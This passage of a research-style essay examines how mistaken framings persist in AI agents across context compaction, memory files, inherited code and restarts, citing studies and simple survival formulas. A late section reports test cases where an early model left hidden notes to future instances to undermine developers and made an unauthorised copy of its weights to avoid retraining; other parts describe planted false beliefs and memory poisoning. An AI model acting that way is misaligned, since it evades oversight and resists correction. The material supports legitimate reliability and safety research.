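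The user's instruction was still in the context, word for word, in all these runs, but the agent followed the summary's version. Keeping the original request therefore doesn't reliably protect against a bad paraphrase of it.

Min and Chen also tested whether the entries caused the failures. A separate judge model scored every entry, and the harness deleted the unsupported ones before the agent saw the summary. With Luna on a new set of AppWorld tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% when nothing was compacted. The other three combinations of model and benchmark gained between 2.1 and 7.1 points.

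One of those tasks asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the meditation line instead of setting it to "no". It made this mistake in two of three runs. In the third, it got the task right despite the same summary entry, so a bad entry makes the error more likely but doesn't guarantee it. With that entry removed from the summary, the agent succeeded every time.

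This is strong evidence that agents act on what is in a summary, but weaker evidence that an earlier framing survives. In 15 of the 29 cases the summary had changed the meaning of the task, and in 5 it had added a made-up deliverable. At most 6 cases involved an earlier choice by the agent, and that group also includes partial results presented as complete. So most of the errors seem to have started when the model wrote the summary. The cases also come from only ten task scenarios, and language models did the tracing.

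Errors introduced by a summary can persist just as earlier ones do. In another case from the *Slipstream* study by Chen, Pan and colleagues, an agent had identified an 18-inch-tall sideshow performer as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent then searched for the wrong man and never returned to the right one.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 calls a similar problem "context poisoning". While the model was playing Pokémon, false information about the state of the game got into its goals and summary. The report describes such errors as slow to undo and says the model could fixate on impossible goals. This is an observation from a game, and the report doesn't count how often the problem occurred or compare the result with a clean context.

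### Planted goals and planted claims

A direct test would plant a false belief in an agent's history, compact the history, and measure how often the agent still acts on the belief, compared with one agent that keeps the full history and another that starts clean. The closest experiments plant something in the history but don't compact it.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models ran a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt told them to maximize profit, while other messages pressed them to favor companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually gave in over 30 steps. The newer models kept to the profit goal when they started from the beginning. But when they continued GPT-4o-mini's transcript for ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted from that goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning seemed to recognize the profit goal but struggled to pursue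 it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

A second test used each model's own history. After the model had worked toward profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did much better, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. For some models, a record of past behavior can outweigh a correct instruction at the top of the context. But these are 2025 models, and the effect varied a lot between the hedge fund simulation and a second one set in an emergency room.

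The effect compaction would have had here is unclear. A summary would have removed most of the trades that set the pattern, but it might also have recorded the drifted goal in one plain sentence and left out the pressure that led to it.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) shows how much repetition matters. Several agents were scheduling a meeting through shared message boards, and hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was away all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, the researchers asked the agent again with different messages removed.

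| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| A selected set of supporting messages | 2% |

Removing the whole set of messages raised correct answers from 18% to 80%, so the belief depended mostly on text in the context. Removing one message did little because others repeated the claim. Compaction removes nearly all the repetitions, which should help, but the experiment doesn't show whether one confident line in a summary would be enough to sustain the belief.

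*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing repeated compaction. It studied agents that rewrite a short text memory after every step, using the previous memory and the latest observation. In one run examined claim by claim, a false claim persisted from one memory to the next even after observations that should have corrected it. The argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single run.

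### When compaction removes the framing

Summaries leave out most of what an agent wrote, and that can include its mistakes. In Min and Chen's data, only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% three summaries later. Some presumably disappeared because the agent had done them. Yet every summary, first or later, had about four such items, because the model kept writing new ones. The counts don't show whether the new items were unrelated to the old ones or were the same misreading of the task in different words.

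Summarizing can also correct an error. In the math runs by Li, Zhang and colleagues, summaries corrected more answers than they spoiled, and in *CompAct-Bench* one summary recovered clues the agent had overlooked. So the model's old text influences the summary but doesn't fully determine it.

A summarizer that isn't the working model might be less influenced by the earlier framing. In a related experiment, Min and Chen found that when the working model judged the entries of its own summary, reliability fell below that of the unfiltered summaries in three of four settings, while a separate judge improved reliability in all four. Bias toward its own view may not be the reason, because the working model was also less consistent. When asked the same questions five times, it changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for the separate judge.

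Even a filter that judges sources well would miss some framings, because an entry can draw a wrong conclusion from a real observation and still have a source. For example, the filter would keep the mistaken "flaky" label because the test did fail once and pass once.

Dropping a framing also differs from correcting it. If the summary omits the "flaky" label, the agent will look at the failing test again without that assumption. It may find the bug, or it may run the test twice, see it pass the second time, and call it flaky again.

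### Survival over many compactions

Suppose a framing survives each compaction with probability s. If the compactions are independent, it survives n of them with probability

P(n) = sⁿ.

| s | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Ten compactions is a realistic number. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, GPT models averaged 15 to 28 per run when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens. Over that many compactions, a small difference in s decides whether a framing is likely to disappear early or last the whole session. When s is 0.9, half of all framings are gone after about seven compactions, and when it is 0.99, that takes 69.

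Real survival rates aren't constant, however. If 20.5% of unsupported items survived each summary, under 1% would be left after three, but Min and Chen found 5.3%. The same happens with user restrictions. In one benchmark, about one of a task's three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about one still remained after ten, when a constant rate of loss would have left almost none.

The likely reason is that some items survive compaction much more reliably than others. Suppose half of an agent's framings have s = 0.5 and the other half 0.99. About 75% survive the first compaction. After ten, about 45% remain, nearly all of them from the 0.99 half, whereas a constant survival rate of 75% would leave about 5%. A test with a single compaction can therefore greatly understate how well framings survive a long session.

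The model also has to allow for framings that come back. If a lost framing returns with probability r before the next compaction is over, the chance that the agent holds it changes from Pₙ to

Pₙ₊₁ = s × Pₙ + r × (1 − Pₙ),

which settles at r / (1 − s + r). With s = 0.9 and r = 0.05, that is one third, however long the session runs. A misreading that the task's wording invites could have a fairly high r, because the same model keeps reading the same words.

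Acting on a framing raises s, partly by giving the summarizer more places to find it. If a framing appears in m places and each makes it into the summary with probability q, at least one does with probability

s = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

With q = 0.5, a remark that the agent made once has an even chance of surviving a compaction. If the agent has also planned around the remark, changed a command because of it and reported progress based on it, the context reflects the remark in four places, and s rises to 0.94. If the agent keeps acting on it at that rate, the chance of surviving ten compactions rises from 0.1% to 52%. The true gain is probably smaller, because one model reads all four places and so they aren't really independent.

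An agent's actions also change what it will see later. In another of the hedge fund tests by Menon and colleagues, the agent had to minimize emissions until it passed a threshold, then return to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini kept minimizing emissions for ten steps past the threshold, and then newer models took over. Most of them correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly. But they didn't sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought, although the prompt required them to use the whole budget, so the portfolio still reflected the old goal.

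In the login repair, the equivalent action is to mark the flaky test to be skipped. Until then, the agent could notice a pattern in the failures on any test run. Afterward the failure no longer appears, and the agent can correctly write in each new summary that all the tests which ran have passed. It no longer gets the evidence that could have lowered s, and deleting the whole conversation wouldn't restore that evidence, because the skip mark is in the code.

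## How an earlier framing survives a restart

A restart deletes the conversation, which is the most direct way for one instance's framing to influence the next, but the framing can still survive in three ways. The old instance may have written it into a file that the new one reads. The old instance may also have written code based on it, which later instances build on and imitate. And both instances run on the same model, which may reach the same view again when given the same task.

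In the login repair, the bug could stay hidden after a restart if the progress log labels the test "flaky", if the code still marks the test as skipped, or if the new instance concludes from its own test runs that the test is flaky.

### False beliefs in files

In the experiment closest to a restart loop, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026, *Is this machine playing?*) put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island, each with a virtual body and no particular task. Every hour for 30 hours, the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island. Only the agent's own files survived, mainly notes on past events and useful techniques, along with any scripts it had written.

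The researchers then gave these agents four tasks and compared them with agents whose notes were empty. The notes generally helped. Agents with notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while those without got 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower, but two agents with notes built towers of only four blocks, lower than any built by an agent without notes.

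One weak builder, agent 7, had wrongly recorded that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this, the agent's towers became significantly taller over five runs. By contrast, another agent built six towers on average with its notes intact, but only two after the researchers erased a sound technique for making extra blocks.

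The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, but they could still correct it later. One agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock couldn't be placed, but it later placed the rock at a greater height and used it to reach the highest point.

Some memory entries are wrong when the agent first writes them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined two personal agents after conversations that contained proposals the user never acknowledged. Of the proposals the agents stored in long-term memory, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information. A compaction summary can also state a guess as fact, but the next summary may drop the claim, while a memory file keeps it until someone edits the file.

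*MemDoctor* (2026) measured the effect of distorted memory entries by planting errors in the memory of an agent running Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted entries remained. They raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. The failure rate rose by 68 points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or saved images did.

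Coding agents are often better placed to check an inherited framing, because a new instance that reads in a log that a test is "flaky" can still run the test. But checking only helps if the agent acts on the result. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a math problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognized that the correct answer was 61 but still doubled it and answered 122.

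Deleting a suspect entry may not help much either, because the agent still lacks the information that a false entry replaced. *StateWise* (2026) tested agents on 150 cases in which one memory record was correct, corrupted or missing. The agents scored 80.7% on outcomes with the correct record and 45.3% with no record, only modestly better than with the corrupted one.

False entries can also multiply over many rounds. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions from a store of records and added each answer to the store. No records were ever deleted. The stores nearly always ended up mostly true or mostly false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended in the middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 20 runs ended with a mostly false store.

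When every record the agent retrieved was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time when they had little prior knowledge of the fact, and 41% when they had a lot. A belief about one project's tests falls in the first group because nothing in the model's training could contradict it. A filter that admitted only entries consistent with the existing store made the problem worse, because most stored entries were false and the filter rejected true ones that contradicted them. Correcting the store early worked better than the same effort later. These were artificial question-and-answer tests, and the results varied a lot with the method for choosing which records the agent read.

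### The keyword that CURSED defined twice

Willison (2025) recounts in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months* that Huntley's programming language began with a one-line request to Claude for a language like Go, but with all the keywords swapped for Gen Z slang. For example, functions begin with `slay` instead of Go's `func`. The choice of keywords was therefore most of the original idea.

The project's specifications described the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits a program's text into keywords, names and symbols. This description defined one keyword twice, for two opposing scenarios. An instance that implemented one definition violated the other, and the files didn't show which one Huntley wanted. Huntley noticed the conflict only after a month, by which time the loop had wasted a lot of work. He blames the operator, not the tool, and advises checking the specifications whenever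 a loop is building the wrong thing.

Restarting couldn't solve the problem, because every new instance read the same contradictory file. It may even have helped hide the contradiction. An agent that implemented one definition and then read the other in the same conversation might have detected the clash. In the loop, one instance could implement the first definition and another could read the second, and neither would have a record of what the other had done unless one of them wrote it down. Tests may not have helped either, since an agent that writes tests from a contradictory specification can check the code against either half of it.

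Huntley often deletes the plan file, either because the loop has completed everything on it or because the work has gone off track. The plan records what earlier instances judged to be finished, which bugs they thought mattered and what they thought should come next. The planning prompt has the agent use an existing plan as the starting point for its research, so an agent that updates an old plan may keep its wrong priorities. Without the old plan, the agent has to compare the code with the specifications from scratch. Deleting the plan also discards useful entries, such as bugs that an instance noticed while working on something else, and the new planning run has to find them again.

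A new plan couldn't have fixed the lexer, though, because the planning run uses the specifications as its standard. Deleting a file removes a framing only if that file is its sole source.

The prompt is the most durable of the files. Instances edit the plan in every iteration, so they have many chances to remove a wrong line. Only the developer edits the prompt, and each instance receives it as an instruction rather than a claim to check. A restart loop therefore preserves the human's framing better than any instance's, which is usually what the developer wants. With ordinary compaction, the agent's paraphrase may replace the user's wording the first time the context is compacted. This can lose sound instructions, but it can also remove mistaken ones.

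### Code that later instances imitate

An earlier framing can also survive a restart in the code the agent has already written. In *Harness engineering* (2026), Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI describes an internal product written entirely by Codex, about a million lines in five months. Codex copied patterns in the existing code, including poor ones, so the code drifted. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning it up. They later wrote rules, such as preferring shared utilities to new helper functions, and set up background agents to find violations and propose repairs.

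A new instance has good reason to imitate existing code, because consistency is usually good and the code is the best evidence of what the developers want. But it can't tell which parts were decisions and which were an earlier instance's guesses. Even a practice that makes sense for the whole project can hide a wrong framing. Lopopolo's team often reruns flaky tests so that they don't delay the work. Under that policy, the login bug would have looked like another flaky test.

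An error can also return after someone has deleted it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction:

1. An agent writes a faulty general rule into its memory.
2. It follows the rule in later tasks and stores records of what it did.
3. Someone deletes the rule, but the records remain.
4. An agent that draws lessons from those records writes the same rule again.

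In the login repair, a developer might delete the "flaky" label from the log but leave the skip mark in the code. A new instance that finds the mark may well infer that the test was flaky.

Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping such rules does harm. Their agents derived guidance from past records and either stored it for later tasks or discarded it after use. Both versions kept the records. The table shows success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning in two simulated settings, household chores and online shopping.

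| Model and task | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance was better in every case, though the difference was small where the agent already did well. The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker, because the study found only a statistical association between faulty rules and later ones. For a restart loop, the results suggest recording the two test runs but leaving out the conclusion that the test is flaky, so that the next instance can draw its own conclusion from the runs.

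The most thorough way to stop old code from carrying an earlier framing into a new session is to throw the code away. Dex now prefers this when a loop's changes conflict with newer work, and reruns the same prompt on the fresh code. CURSED was implemented three times, first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig. Each rewrite was a chance to drop the old code's patterns, but a loop that rebuilds from the same specifications would keep any errors in them.

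### Inherited goal drift

An agent can inherit a wrong goal as well as a wrong fact. In Menon and colleagues' simulated hedge fund, several newer models continued GPT-4o-mini's drift away from the profit goal. The drift score ran from 0 (all the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it in other stocks).

A longer record made recovery harder. In one version, the agent had to minimize emissions for a set period and then return to pursuing profit. When that period had lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently got back to 0 within ten steps of taking over. When it had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. The effect was much weaker in the emergency room simulation, where most models recovered fully, perhaps because sorting a queue of patients is simpler than managing a portfolio.

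How often a model followed the system prompt didn't predict whether it would recover. When the system prompt and user message had opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift.

The new models in these tests received the whole transcript, which a restart would have deleted. They also inherited the portfolio, which a restart would have left in place, including the environmental stocks that most of them failed to sell. The equivalent in a coding project is a new instance that writes sound code but leaves its predecessor's bad design alone. GPT-5-mini had trouble returning fully to the profit goal under a vaguer prompt, but did so consistently when told explicitly that the budget included the stocks it already held. Telling each new instance that it can revise existing work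 might help in the same way. Menon and colleagues didn't test an agent that received only the portfolio and a short handoff note, which would be the closest match to a restart.

### The model as a carrier

Restarting a loop changes the context but usually keeps the model, so habits from training can survive. Huntley's trouble with placeholders is probably an example. He thinks Claude tends to write minimal code because its training rewarded code that compiles. If so, a new instance would have the habit even without seeing its predecessors' work. Placeholders already in the project may also encourage it, and it would be hard to tell how much each cause contributes.

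*The Coming Loop* describes a similar interaction between a model's habits and its code. Models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local defense, such as a fallback for malformed data, when it would be better to make malformed data impossible. As a loop repeats this, the program appears more robust but becomes harder to understand. This account is based on one experienced programmer's judgment rather than on measurement.

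Some mistakes don't come from such a tendency. On the simulated island, all 13 agents had the same model and instructions, but they recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none. If someone had erased Agent 7's belief about stacking blocks, it probably wouldn't have come back often. The chance that a new instance will reach an old framing on its own must therefore vary a great deal between framings.

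If an earlier framing survives a restart because the model itself tends to produce it, another instance of the same model is a poor check, since it has the same tendencies even though it hasn't read the old reasoning. Macedo recommends using a different model as the judge when a loop can't rely on an objective test.

### Extending the survival model

A framing that survives each compaction with probability s survives n of them with probability sⁿ. The model for restarts needs three other quantities:

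- f, the chance that the first instance writes its framing into a file
- d, the chance that each iteration removes it from the file
- g, the chance that the current instance reaches the framing afresh.

After n renewals, the file still contains the framing with probability f(1 − d)ⁿ. The current instance lacks the framing only if the file lacks it and the instance doesn't reach it afresh, so the chance that it holds the framing is

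R(n) = 1 − (1 − f(1 − d)ⁿ)(1 − g).

For a compacted agent without files, the summary takes the place of the file:

C(n) = 1 − (1 − sⁿ)(1 − g).

If the compacted agent has the same files as well, the framing has to be absent from both:

B(n) = 1 − (1 − sⁿ)(1 − f(1 − d)ⁿ)(1 − g).

The table uses f = 0.2, d = 0.02, g = 0.1 and s = 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real agents. The formulas assume that the carriers are independent.

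| Renewals | Restart with files | Compaction without files | Compaction with the same files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Compaction without files keeps more of the old framing at first, but from the 19th renewal the restart loop keeps more, because a line in a file stays until an agent removes it, while a summary has to be rewritten at each renewal. Compaction loses this later advantage of keeping less if the compacted agent has the same files, as most coding agents do. The framing can then survive in the summary as well as the files, so the compacted agent always keeps at least as much of it as the restarted agent, though the difference after 30 renewals is only three points.

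The result also depends heavily on how much the agent writes down. If the first instance is certain to record its framing (f = 1), the restart figure after ten renewals rises from 0.25 to 0.84, about twice the figure for compaction without files. Thorough handoff notes can therefore preserve more of an old framing than a series of summaries does.

So far, the assumption has been that a framing an instance reaches afresh does not affect later instances. In practice, the instance could write that framing into the file again, as in error reproduction. Suppose each such instance also has a 20% chance of writing it back, and that a compacted agent can likewise pass on a framing it has reached again.

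| Renewals | Restart with files | Compaction without files |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Long run | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The restart loop now overtakes compaction only after 66 renewals, and by then both are slightly above one half. When the task itself keeps leading the agent to the same framing, the choice between the two designs makes little difference in the long run.

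The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. A request that is easy to misread makes it more likely that an instance will write the misreading down, that later instances will leave it in place, and that they will misread the request the same way on their own. The formulas also assume that an instance always adopts a framing it finds in a file. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tests adoption separately by comparing, for each task, a run without memory with runs where the agent sees a memory entry only at the first step, at every step, or only from the third step on. These comparisons show whether the entry changes the agent's first action, whether the change persists, and whether the agent recovers. Similar experiments on handoff files could replace the illustrative numbers with measured ones.

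### Notes to future instances

An instance could also try to influence later ones on purpose. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model, describes an example. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found cases in which an early version of the model left hidden notes to future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and the card doesn't report how often they occurred.

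Anthropic attributes most of Apollo's findings to the early version's tendency to follow harmful system prompts too readily, which Anthropic later reduced. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal whatever the consequences. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the released model, but believed, based on similar scenarios, that the released model behaved roughly like other models in use.

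In another test in the card, the model found planted evidence that its developers would retrain it for military use, made an unauthorized copy of its weights, and then left an open note explaining its reasons to future instances. Anthropic concedes that the scenario was somewhat implausible.

Monitoring of more recent models has been more reassuring. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and did so to finish the user's task, not for a goal of its own. Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight when it monitored Mythos 5.1. A scheme that relied on notes to later instances would count as such behavior, although a monitor could miss a note that looks like an ordinary progress log.

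Being able to write to a file extends an instance's effective horizon, meaning the stretch of later work it can influence. Ordinary handoffs depend on this. On the simulated island, agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It began each session by reading the list of what it had already built and choosing a shape that was missing. The project continued for most of the run, although no context lasted more than an hour.

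The survival model gives a rough idea of the scale. If each iteration removes a note with probability 0.02, the number of later instances that find it is, on average,

(1 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 49.

If every instance takes 20 steps, a note from one of them is present during about 980 later steps. A summary line that has a 0.9 probability of surviving each compaction lasts for nine compactions on average.

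A note left by an earlier instance may not affect a later one. The later instance also reads the original prompt, and it may ignore a note that conflicts with the prompt or mention the note to the developer. A deliberate note could last longer than an accidental one, because the instance that wrote it can repeat it in several places or put it where later instances rarely edit. Compaction doesn't prevent any of this, because a compacted agent can usually write to the same files and also writes its own summary.

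### Inspecting files and summaries

Files give a person more chances to find a wrong framing. A developer can read the plan or the log at any time, check the Git history to see which commit added a line, and delete that line before the next instance starts. Cloos and colleagues could establish the effect of agent 7's belief because they could erase it and rerun the agent. Lopopolo's team keeps plans and decision records in the repository and automatically checks for outdated documents. The team also replaced a long AGENTS.md that had filled up with stale rules with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

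Summaries are shorter, and each is in one place. A person could read a 3,000-token summary in about ten minutes. But compaction happens mid-session, often without a pause for anyone to read the summary, and the next one may replace it. If the harness saves the full conversation, a reviewer can check the summary against it later, unless the summary is encrypted, as OpenAI's is.

The amount of text can make an earlier framing hard to find in files. The notes on the simulated island grew steadily over the 30 hours, and a framing can also be in the code, where it doesn't look like a belief. Huntley describes the CURSED repository as full of garbage, temporary files and binaries, which makes an unwanted note easy to overlook. The contradictory specification was in plain text for the whole month. Reviewing only the lines that each commit adds to the prompt, specifications, plan and log would be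 much less work than reviewing the code, but it would miss a test that an instance marked to be skipped.
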